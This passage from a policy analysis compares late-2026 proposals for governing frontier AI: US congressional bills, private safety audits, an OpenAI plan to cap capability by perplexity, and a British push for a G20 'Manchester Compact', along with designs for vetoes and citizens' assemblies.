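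Rep. Sara Jacobs's office outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill, like the MONITOR and SAFE acts, would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's July version would have overridden much of what California, New York and Illinois require.

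Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which helps Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs. Their bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Only one of the three newest proposals, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Private auditing may therefore become normal before Congress has decided who licenses the auditors or what should happen after a bad audit report.

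### Agreements between companies and countries

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10.

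Perplexity is easy to measure and gives everyone a single number to compare. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable. He also argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that perplexity would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

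Even with a better measure, the companies would still set the limit and judge one another's safeguards, and a developer that refused to join would not be bound by it. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI's June plan already asked for legal certainty so that developers could work together on safety. The SAFE AI Act would avoid both problems within the United States, because CAISI would set the limits and every covered company would have to obey them.

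Covering foreign developers would require an international agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would address human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach most frontier developers.

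The compact would also give countries without a frontier developer some influence over the rules, which the all-affected principle supports. But Burnham has described shared principles rather than a body that could block a model. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he wants to settle those principles before introducing a British AI bill. Each government would still need its own law to enforce the principles.

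### Combining the designs

Lawmakers could combine parts of these plans, such as compulsory testing from OpenAI's, randomly assigned evaluators from Anthropic's and emergency orders from the FRONTIER Act. They could also make a provisional order lapse after two weeks unless a judge upheld it, as Anthropic's options would allow, instead of barring court review for up to 45 days.

Requiring several bodies to agree before they can block a model means they wrongly block fewer safe models but miss more dangerous ones, the opposite of what happens when each body has its own veto. If an evaluator, an agency and a court each make independent mistakes 16% of the time, they stop a dangerous model only about 59% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 0.4% of the time. A commerce secretary acting alone with the same accuracy would stop 84% of dangerous models and wrongly block 16% of safe ones. Letting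 the secretary act first and requiring the others to confirm the order would allow a fast response while reducing the risk of a long, mistaken shutdown.

The effect of a missed deadline could also depend on the kind of release. Khan's limited extension would suit a hosted model, but a missed deadline should never count as permission to publish weights.

The two companies' plans and the two July bills give citizens' assemblies no formal role. Anthropic's plan comes closest, since it calls for "civil society" to have a say when the agency reviews which developers the rules cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question that suits an assembly well. As the bill stands, those verifiers would be private firms, working within rules written by an official whom the commerce secretary appoints.

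Congress could instead ask an assembly to recommend the level of risk, and require the official to adopt the recommendation or explain publicly why not. The July bill allows 180 days to write the rules, about as long as a Danish consensus conference takes to organise. The assembly would have to start well before the bill passed, because the official must also publish the draft rules and consider comments within those 180 days.
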